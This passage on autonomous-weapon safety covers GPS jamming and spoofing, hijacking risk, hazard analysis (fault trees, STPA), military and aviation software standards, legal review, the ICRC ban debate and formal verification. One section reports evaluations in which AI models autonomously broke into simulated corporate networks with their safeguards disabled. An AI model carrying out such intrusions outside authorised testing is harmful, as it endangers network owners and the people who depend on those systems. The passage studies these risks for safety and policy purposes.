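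### Jamming and spoofing

An enemy can also interfere with a weapon without breaking into any software. Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Both work against satellite navigation, which many weapons depend on.

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which it sent the signal. If the signal from satellite *i* appears to take *t*<sub>i</sub> seconds to arrive, and the receiver's clock is wrong by *b* seconds, then:

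distance to satellite *i* = *c* × (*t*<sub>i</sub> − *b*)

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The receiver has to find four unknown numbers, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. If one signal seems to arrive a millionth of a second late, the receiver overestimates that satellite's distance by 300 metres.

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer 20 kilometres from the munition is a thousand times closer, and the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Each watt from the jammer therefore arrives about a million times stronger than a watt from the satellite, if the antennas are similar and no hills are in the way.

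A jammed munition usually detects that it has lost the satellite signal, and it can fall back on its motion sensors. The software calculates speed and then position from the acceleration these sensors measure, so a small error grows quickly. If a sensor reads too high by a constant amount *a*, the calculated position is off by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

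Spoofing is harder than jamming but more dangerous, because the receiver continues to report a position that is wrong. If a commander draws the search area to end 200 metres short of a village, and false signals shift the munition's estimated position by 300 metres in the wrong direction, the munition can search 100 metres inside the village while its software calculates that it is still within the boundary. Cheap motion sensors may not reveal this shift, because after ten minutes their own error could be six times as large.

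Designers can protect weapons against jamming and false signals in several ways. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an enemy can't easily forge but can still jam. Special antennas can weaken signals coming from a jammer's direction. A weapon can also compare its camera's view of the ground with stored images, as the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike apparently did, though this works less well at night, over snow or in a city that shelling has changed. An operator watching the video might also notice houses where there should be fields, if the video gets through.

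### Why jamming favours autonomy

The link that carries the video can also be jammed, so designers of an operator-controlled munition have to decide in advance what it will do when the link fails. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy with enough jammers can stop every munition the army launches, but if it continues, nobody can call it off.

Invented figures can illustrate why an army might want munitions that continue attacking despite jamming. An army launches 100 munitions that need an operator, and jamming stops 70 of them. Of the 30 that get through, 2 per cent, or 0.6 on average, head for the wrong target, and operators abort two-thirds of those, leaving about 29 good hits and 0.2 mistaken ones. The army then switches to munitions that choose targets by themselves, and 90 of the 100 get through. With the same error rate and no aborts, they make about 88 good hits and 1.8 mistaken ones.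 Good hits triple, but mistaken ones increase ninefold, because there are more attacks and nobody can stop the bad ones.

Designers in the war in Ukraine have responded to jamming by building drones that can attack without a radio link. The Molniya that reached Zaporizhzhia had no such link, so Ukrainian crews had no signal to jam and the Russian operators could not abort the attack. The threat of jamming therefore probably contributed to the three deaths there, even if nobody was jamming that day. The Ukrainian quadcopters tested near Bakhmut reportedly also attacked without a link.

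Many Ukrainian drones automate only the last stretch of the flight, after the pilot has picked the target. The link between pilot and drone is often weakest then, because the drone is low, hills and buildings block the signal, and the jammer may be beside the target. If the link fails in the last few seconds and a family walks into view, the pilot can't turn the drone away.

Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands and isn't affected by radio noise. The operator can abort right up to impact. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it suits a drone hunting vehicles near the front better than one flying 40 kilometres to a city. An army could also program its autonomous munitions to attack only a target that a person approved before the link failed, and otherwise to crash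 somewhere harmless. It would lose some munitions to jamming, but a person would have approved every attack.

### Is lawful software bound to be exploitable?

Removing the link also makes a weapon much harder to take over in flight. Klincewicz (2015) considered this defence in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* and still concluded that armies should never deploy autonomous weapons.

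The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Robots don't panic or take revenge, so with such a governor they might commit fewer crimes than soldiers do. Klincewicz replied that the governor would first have to work out which consequences of an attack were relevant, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem.

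Klincewicz explained the frame problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its engineers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, runs out of time listing everything it should ignore.

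An ethical governor would face this problem on a battlefield, and it would also have to recognise things such as a fighter dressed as a civilian. Klincewicz argued that any software able to do both would be enormously complex. Complex software has more bugs, some of which attackers can exploit. A weapon that was better at obeying the law would therefore be easier to hijack, and a hijacked weapon would do far more harm than the crimes the governor prevented.

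The claim that more complex software is more vulnerable is partly right. The number of flaws an attacker can use is roughly the number of lines of code, times the flaws per line, times the share of flaws useful in an attack, times the share of those an outsider can reach. A program with a million lines and one flaw in every 2,000 would have 500 flaws. If 2 per cent of them are useful in an attack and an outsider can reach a tenth of those, the program would have one usable flaw on average, and a 63 per cent chance of at least one. With ten times as much code and the same proportions, the chance is over 99.9 per cent.

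The proportions don't have to stay the same, however. If the designers route every outside message through a small program that checks it, an outsider may be able to reach only a hundredth of the useful flaws in the original million lines, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The designers could then add a large ethical governor behind that program without giving an outsider much more to attack. Mathematical proof can further reduce flaws in the small program. These measures help less against someone who tampers with updates or maintenance equipment, who can reach much more of the code.

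Klincewicz also assumed that the weapon must make the legal judgement itself. A commander who sends a munition to find radars on an empty stretch of sea has made most of that judgement before launch. Klincewicz accepted that sealed weapons, with no outside link, might suit deserts and open water, but objected that they would be less useful elsewhere and that nobody would clearly be responsible for the deaths they caused. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was close to a sealed weapon, but its operators sent it into a city. Nothing in the public descriptions of its code resembles an ethical governor. Its software was dangerous mainly because it was too simple to take account of people, whereas Klincewicz's argument was about the dangers of complex software.

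Machine learning, which Klincewicz did not explicitly consider as a way to solve these problems, complicates the argument further. A neural network can replace thousands of hand-written rules, so the weapon can become more capable without much more code of its own. But an enemy may not need a bug to mislead it, since a decoy or a printed pattern can be enough.

The two military incidents that Klincewicz cited are weak evidence of hijacking. Militants in Iraq recorded video from US Predator drones but could not steer them. The United States lost a stealth RQ-170 drone in 2011, but hacking was only one possible explanation. Both aircraft also depended on links to human operators, so the incidents count at least as much against remote control as against autonomy.

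Klincewicz acknowledged assuming that hijacked weapons would be worse than soldiers who break the law. Whether this is true depends on figures that nobody has. If autonomous weapons would prevent 100 unlawful deaths in a war, and a hijacking would kill 1,000 people, the argument succeeds only if the chance of a hijacking is above 10 per cent. Hijacking a single munition with one small warhead and two hours of flight would probably kill far fewer than 1,000 people, but a malicious update to thousands of munitions could kill far more.

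The phrase "bound to be exploitable" is therefore too strong. But an army would be unwise to assume that nobody will hack its weapons, so it should limit in advance how much harm a hijacked weapon could do.

### AI and the search for vulnerabilities

When Klincewicz wrote, finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software took scarce experts weeks or months. AI models can now do much of this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures their progress by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026, according to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

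Eight months later, two OpenAI models completed a much harder test. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger protections, and its builders had left no deliberate way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If the runs were independent, its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

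The conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with cyber-attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

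AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on an enterprise network, the kind a large company uses, not on weapons. These networks run common software that the models have probably read a great deal about, and an attacker can usually try again after a mistake. A munition may have an unusual processor, a secret message format and a radio that is switched on for only twenty minutes. An attacker may need to be near the munition or to have captured one. Success against a company network doesn't show that a model could steer a munition or disable its abort function.

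The results matter more for the computers around a weapon than for the weapon itself. Planners, suppliers and maintenance depots use many ordinary office machines, and an intruder there could alter target data or a software update without touching the munition. The US test teams of 2012 to 2017 used default passwords to get into weapons and didn't need advanced AI. The biggest change since then is that more people could do the same, at lower cost.

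Tests on real products are somewhat closer to tests on weapons. The security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard tasks from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

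Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them first. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux kernel project had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported his remarks on 3 November. Linux is a free operating system that also runs on small computers like the Nvidia modules in the Molniya. Most of those flaws would be useless for attacking a drone, because they are in parts of Linux that the drone doesn't use or that outsiders can't reach. But somebody still has to check which ones matter and update the drones already in storage.

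At that point experts had not seen attacks rise in step with the number of discoveries. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). All the weaknesses involved were familiar mistakes, which attackers were exploiting faster and more cheaply. The US audits had found many familiar mistakes in weapons too.

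Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, has argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This is especially true of weapons, because patches take time to test. When a software company publishes a patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need 60 days to turn that information into a working attack, and the army needs 120 days to test and install the patch, its weapons are exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the weapons are exposed for 119 days. The army can shorten this period by testing less, but then it may put a new fault into every munition it updates.

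### Deaths from cyber-attacks on weapons

GAO warned in 2018 that a cyber-attack on a weapon could cost lives, but did not describe a case in which one had. The real attacks it cited were on civilian targets, such as a credit-reporting company, a retailer and a Jeep that researchers hacked as a demonstration. No one reportedly died from the Predator or RQ-170 incidents.

A lack of published cases would be weak evidence that there have been none. An army whose weapon killed its own soldiers after an intrusion would have good reason not to tell the enemy that the attack had worked. The attacker would also keep quiet so that it could use the same method again. If ten such incidents had occurred, and each had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 per cent chance that all ten had stayed secret.

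Investigators might also fail to recognise an attack. When the testers restarted the US system, its operators thought it was another ordinary crash. After the Lohatlha accident, inspectors could examine a broken pin, but altered software may leave no visible damage, and the warhead may destroy the computer that ran it.

Such deaths may also be rare or may never have happened. Jamming a drone or shooting it down is usually simpler than taking it over, and a state that has found a way into an enemy's missiles may prefer to save that access for a major war. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need a record of the commands and data a weapon received, stored where an intruder couldn't alter it. Such a record can survive a crash, since Ukrainian experts read data from the computers in wrecked Molniyas. But designers have to include a recorder, and commanders have to allow it,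 which those in charge of the US Patriots in 1991 refused to do.

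## Hazard analysis, standards and approval before fielding

In hazard analysis, engineers look for dangers in a weapon while it is still a design, before any version exists to test. They start from an event that must never happen and work back to whatever could cause it. They then write the resulting constraints on the software as requirements.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top of a page, lists its direct causes underneath, then lists the causes of those causes, and so on down to failures of single parts. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together.

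For the loitering munition, the top event might be an explosion on the launch rail. Suppose this happens only if the arming switch closes early, which occurs once in 1,000 launches, and a stray firing signal arrives, which occurs once in 10,000. If the two faults are independent, an explosion would occur once in 10 million launches. But if damp in a shared connector causes both faults together once in 100,000 launches, the risk is about 100 times higher. To build a good fault tree, the analyst has to look for such shared causes.

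Fault tree analysis suits switches and connectors because engineers can measure how often they fail. The probability that software will fail is harder to estimate. The munition that killed the infantry in the captured launcher is harder still to analyse this way, because no part of it failed. Nancy Leveson, the MIT software-safety researcher, adapted fault trees to software in the 1980s, and an analyst could have added a branch for friendly troops in an enemy truck. But nothing in a tree of component failures would lead the analyst to think of that branch.

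### The loitering munition in STPA

Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. The analyst treats the weapon and its users as controllers that give commands and receive information about the results. A command can be unsafe in some circumstances even if the people and equipment all do what they are supposed to.

The analysis starts with a loss, here the death of friendly soldiers, and a hazard that could lead to it, here an armed munition searching with old information about who is in its area. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers. The commander sets the area, the time limit and the kinds of target. The operator can send an abort. The decision software sends the attack command to the guidance software, which steers the munition. The diagram also shows the information each controller receives. In this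 case, the infantry report their position to headquarters, but headquarters does not pass it to the munition.

The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the attack command, they might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The launcher survives and fires on friendly troops |
| The software gives it in the wrong circumstances | Friendly infantry have captured the launcher |
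| The software gives it too early or too late | The truck has left open country and entered a village |
| The command stays in force too long | The munition keeps diving after the camera loses the truck |

In the captured launcher example, the analyst asks why the software would give the command and finds the missing arrow. One possible requirement is that the munition must not start an attack unless it has received an authenticated message less than four minutes old confirming that no friendly troops are in the area or about to enter it.

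The four minutes come from a calculation. If the nearest friendly vehicle is three kilometres from the area and drives at 30 kilometres an hour, it can arrive in six minutes. If a position report takes two minutes to reach headquarters and then the munition, four are left. (A real calculation would also allow for the dive.)

Under this requirement, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the message. The commander could instead use the munition without a link where no friendly troops could arrive during the search. For a two-hour search, the nearest troops would have to be more than 60 kilometres away. Neither option protects civilians, because headquarters doesn't track their movements. The analyst would have to repeat the hazard analysis for them.

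### Does STPA find real hazards?

In an early use of STPA in the 2000s, analysts looked for ways the US ballistic missile defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. According to Leveson, they found so many that the programme delayed deployment and testing for six months to deal with them. In many of the scenarios, every component was working as intended.

Leveson also cites a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the power industry. Analysts applied several methods to a nuclear plant's cooling system without knowing that it had already had an incident. Only the analysts using STPA found the scenario behind it. This is better evidence than a count of hazards, because the hazard was certainly real, but it is a single case.

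More independent comparisons have had less one-sided results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyze three systems, including a train's doors, using fault trees, STPA, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part can fail and what follows. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system. Both methods found about the same number of hazards and nearly all the same types, but STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures.

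These results support using STPA alongside an older method, particularly for weapons that depend on software. They don't show how many hazards every method missed, or whether weapons analysed with STPA kill fewer people by mistake. An analyst who doesn't know that soldiers sometimes drive captured launchers home may miss that case whichever method they use.

### How much rigour the software needs

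Once engineers have a list of hazards, they have to decide how thoroughly to check the software behind each one. In the US armed forces, they follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E. Gill's conference presentation *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) divides the standard's process into eight elements, from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's life. No later edition appears to have replaced the standard. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended text of September 2023 as current.

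For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. A software fault has no comparable failure history, so for software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. The combination gives a criticality level from 1, which requires the most work, to 5:

| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
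|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another controller must complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: people use its information, but need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

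At level 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Level 2 omits the code analysis, and level 3 also omits the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires neither analysis nor testing. If a programme skips level 1 work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official must decide whether to accept that risk.

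A mistaken attack by the loitering munition can kill, so its severity is catastrophic. Because the munition has no radio link, its attack decision falls in the autonomous row, at level 1. Adding an operator with an abort button might move the decision to the semi-autonomous row, but the level would still be 1. If the munition had to wait for approval, and independent backups guarded against each hazard, the level would fall to 2 and the programme could omit the code analysis.

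This gives a contractor some reason to overstate what the operator can do. In the earlier bus example, the operator had four seconds to spare. Someone should therefore time real operators before anyone counts them as a safeguard.

The safety standard uses "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently from Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons. A missile that a person aims is semi-autonomous under the directive, but the code that sets off its warhead can be autonomous under the standard, because nobody can intervene in the last millisecond.

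### The aviation standard and its coverage rule

Civil aviation has a more detailed standard for software, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Software is given a level from A (failure could cause a catastrophe) to E (failure has no effect on safety), based on a separate safety assessment of the aircraft. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. They must also link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it.

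Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

If the munition attacks only when four conditions hold, they have 16 possible combinations. MC/DC needs just five tests:

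| Score at least 0.95 | Inside the area | Within two hours | Track held | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attack |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No attack |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No attack |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No attack |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No attack |

If a programmer typed "or" instead of one of the "ands", at least one of these tests would fail. But code that correctly implements the four conditions passes all five tests and still attacks the captured launcher, because coverage can't reveal a condition that nobody wrote down.

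The rule is even less useful for a learned recogniser. Its program is mostly loops that multiply and add, so one or two photographs can exercise nearly every line. Engineers can therefore reach full coverage and still learn almost nothing about how the recogniser handles buses on wet roads. Its behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. The code analysis in MIL-STD-882E has the same weakness.

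### Standards for learned recognisers

Researchers first tried to adapt the idea of coverage by counting how many of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates, as Pei and colleagues proposed in 2017. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) then found that tests designed to activate more neurons exposed fewer defects and used images that were less natural. A high count was therefore poor evidence of thorough testing.

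Regulators and standards bodies have since concentrated on the training data. The European Union's aviation safety agency published guidance in 2024 on "learning assurance", under which developers define the conditions in which a recogniser will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. Developers using AMLAS, a University of York method, write an argument, with evidence for each step, that a learned component is safe enough for a stated use. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint process standard for AI in aviation.

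All three approaches would help with the loitering munition. A reviewer who read "dry roads, daylight, vehicles seen from 300 to 800 metres" could ask about rain. But an army's list of conditions is harder to keep up to date than an airliner designer's list of runways and weather, because the enemy can disguise its vehicles or buy new trucks.

The United States is also developing its own methods. The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard ways of testing and verifying AI for national security, at suitable levels of classification. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, explains that the memorandum brings testing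 inside the national security agencies, whereas the Biden administration had routed tests of leading AI models through a civilian standards body. Testers will have better access to secret conditions of use, but outsiders will find it harder to check their work.

### Testing and senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive requires work under MIL-STD-882E and also requires developers and users to test both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts. The testers must look for unexpected behaviour and repeatedly test the weapon against cyber-attack. These testing requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, including through faster purchasing routes.

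After the main operational tests, programmes must keep collecting data and check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also show that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. The second requirement makes the first harder to meet, because a quick change leaves less time for testing.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. One programme could therefore comply after 30 trials without a failure, and another after 3,000.

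Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intended, that its design and planned use account for risks to people who are not targets, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings.

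The loitering munition would need both approvals. It would have passed the check on time and area even with its original four requirements, since it killed the infantry inside the right area and after only 70 minutes. In the check on people who are not targets, reviewers might have found the problem if one of them had thought of captured trucks.

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

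- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Exempted weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The exemptions probably cover Patriot and Aegis as their crews used them in the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024. The reason for exempting air defence is sound, since a crew facing 30 missiles can't approve every shot, and the target is usually a machine. But the record suggests that air defence weapons need at least as much scrutiny as the rest.

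The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether a recognition model that engineers retrain every week would ever need a new review.

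Outsiders can't judge how well the review works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Officials later refused to discuss which weapons had been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about a new weapon's design is reasonable, but the department could publish how many weapons it has reviewed and how many it has rejected.

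The rules may change soon. The overdue update to the directive must follow the June memorandum's policy, which calls for faster adoption, fewer "unnecessary barriers" and rigorous testing. A bill covered in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The incident reports could be especially useful because nobody outside the armed forces can currently count such failures.

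### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". This duty begins when a state starts studying or developing the weapon. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

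Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning users can't aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. With a rifle, they can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so they also have to consider whether commanders could use it while distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions.

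They can't do this from a brochure that gives an accuracy of 99 per cent. For the loitering munition, a reviewer would need at least:

- the number of harmless objects in the tests, how many the recogniser flagged, and how the testers chose them
- the weather, ground, viewing angles and civilian traffic the tests covered, and what the munition does outside those conditions
- the longest time between the last human check and the attack
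- the hazards that engineers found but did not remove
- the results of cyber and jamming tests, including what happens when the link fails
- the exact version of the software and weights that the testers used

The surroundings matter as much as the munition, because a far larger share of the objects the recogniser selects are not targets when targets are rare. A lawyer could reasonably approve the munition for use against a depot full of launchers but forbid it in countryside where there are few.

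Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, set a standard of evidence or require states to publish the result. A state can therefore comply without other states being able to tell whether its review was careful. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. As with the directive, it is hard to tell when retraining has altered the function.

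### Should unpredictable weapons be banned?

In 2021 the ICRC called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It said other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, where no civilians are present, and under the supervision of a person who can intervene.

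The ICRC argues that the laws of war bind people, and that a commander must judge before an attack whether it will be lawful. An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack, so the commander may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The less the commander can foresee, the less meaningful that judgement is. Recognition software trained on data makes the problem worse, because even its builders can't predict how it will label every scene.

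The United States and some other governments have argued that existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. In their view, testing and legal review can show whether a particular weapon is acceptable, and a new ban could stop armies from using software that spares civilians. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States gave examples of how such technology could protect civilians, including munitions that destroy themselves and more accurate aim. Supporters of this view can also point out that no weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells, for example, scatter.

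The comparison with artillery is only partly valid. Gunners know roughly how far shells will scatter around the aim point, but a munition that mistakes a bus for a launcher may hit the bus precisely, anywhere in the search area. However, "sufficiently" in the ICRC's proposal is no more exact than "sufficient confidence" in the US directive. An engineer could not tell from either whether one wrong attack in 100 is acceptable.

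Both sides therefore need the same test results, but in practice they differ on what happens when those results are missing or poor. Under the ICRC's rule, a state that can't predict a weapon's effects may not use it. Under existing law, the state that wants the weapon largely decides for itself how much evidence is enough. This is a weakness because trials can establish an error rate of one in 100, but seldom the much lower rates required of a recogniser used among civilians. Limits on time and place are easier to check. For example, an inspector can confirm much more easily that a munition shuts down after 20 minutes than that it will recognise every bus.

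In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

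The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to a treaty. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed from the draft during the last night. For now, each government will continue to decide for itself how much testing makes an autonomous weapon predictable enough to use.

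## Formal proof and runtime monitors

Tests can only sample what a weapon's software does. Formal verification, which is mathematical proof checked by computer, can cover every case, but only for a stated property of a program or of a simplified model. Engineers have used it on an operating system and on part of a military helicopter's software. For components they can't prove correct, such as a machine-learned recogniser, they can add a runtime monitor, a small separate program that checks the system as it runs and blocks or overrides forbidden actions.

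### Checking every state of a model

Suppose an army wants a drone that drops a bomb, and requires that the drone never release it without valid authorisation from headquarters. Before anybody writes code, an engineer describes the design as a model with four modes (searching, tracking, armed and released), and notes in each whether the drone holds a valid authorisation:

| Before | Event | After |
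|---|---|---|
| Searching, no authorisation | The recogniser finds a target | Tracking, no authorisation |
| Tracking, no authorisation | Headquarters authorises the attack | Tracking, authorised |
| Tracking, authorised | The software arms the bomb | Armed, authorised |
| Tracking or armed, authorised | The authorisation expires or headquarters withdraws it | Same mode, no authorisation |
| Armed | The drone reaches the release point | Released, authorisation unchanged |

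The engineer writes the requirement as a formula:

G (released → authorised)

The arrow means "if released, then authorised", and G means that this must hold at every moment of every possible mission.

A model checker is a program that starts from the first state, follows every event that could happen next, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Here it reaches seven of the eight combinations of mode and authorisation. One is "released, no authorisation", so the formula is false, and the program prints the sequence of events that led there. In that sequence, the recogniser finds a target, headquarters authorises the attack, the software arms the bomb, headquarters withdraws the authorisation, and the drone drops the bomb. The fault is in the last row of the table, since the design checks the authorisation before arming the bomb but doesn't check it again before release.

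Flight tests could easily miss this fault. If an authorisation lasts ten minutes and the bomb is armed for two seconds before release, an expiry at a random moment would fall within those two seconds about once in 300 missions. The army would need about 900 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

The engineer changes the last row to require "armed, authorised", and the formula now holds in all six states the drone can reach. But one of those states is "armed, no authorisation", and no event in the model takes the drone out of it. The drone would keep flying with a live bomb until its battery ran out. The model checker reports no error because the formula covers only the bomb's release.

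Each extra yes-or-no fact in a model can double the number of states. Thirty such facts allow about a billion states, and 100 allow about 10<sup>30</sup>. Modern tools don't have to list the states one by one, but engineers still simplify the model, for example by recording whether the drone is inside its search area instead of its exact position. The result then applies to the simplified model, and someone has to show that the real software behaves the same way.

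Some model checkers also calculate probabilities. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used one tool to check the logic of a robot that inspects nuclear stores, and another, PRISM, to calculate its risks. PRISM works from the probability of each step in the model. If an engineer enters a recogniser error rate of 1 in 10,000 but the true rate over wet roads is 1 in 100, PRISM's answer will be badly wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

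### Proving a property of the code

With theorem proving, engineers can reason about the program itself. They describe what each statement in the code does to the computer's memory, then use logical steps to derive the property they want to prove. A computer checks each step. Because the proof treats inputs as unknown numbers, it can cover all of them.

Suppose the drone's code subtracts the time of an authorisation from the current time and releases the bomb only if the result is under 240 seconds. The engineer wants to prove that the drone never acts on an authorisation more than 240 seconds old. The proof fails if the clock counts seconds in a 16-bit number, because the counter returns to zero after 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours and 12 minutes. An authorisation one minute older than that would appear to be one minute old.

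The engineer can use a larger counter, or finish the proof by assuming that no authorisation stays in memory for 18 hours. That assumption seems safe for a drone with a two-hour battery, but it fails if a technician leaves the computer plugged in overnight. The proof at least requires someone to write the assumption down. Before Dhahran, Patriot officials made a similar assumption about how long crews would run the system.

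### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that decides what memory and devices every other program on a computer may use. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the proof. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of C, with 11 of those years spent on the kernel itself and the rest on tools and libraries.

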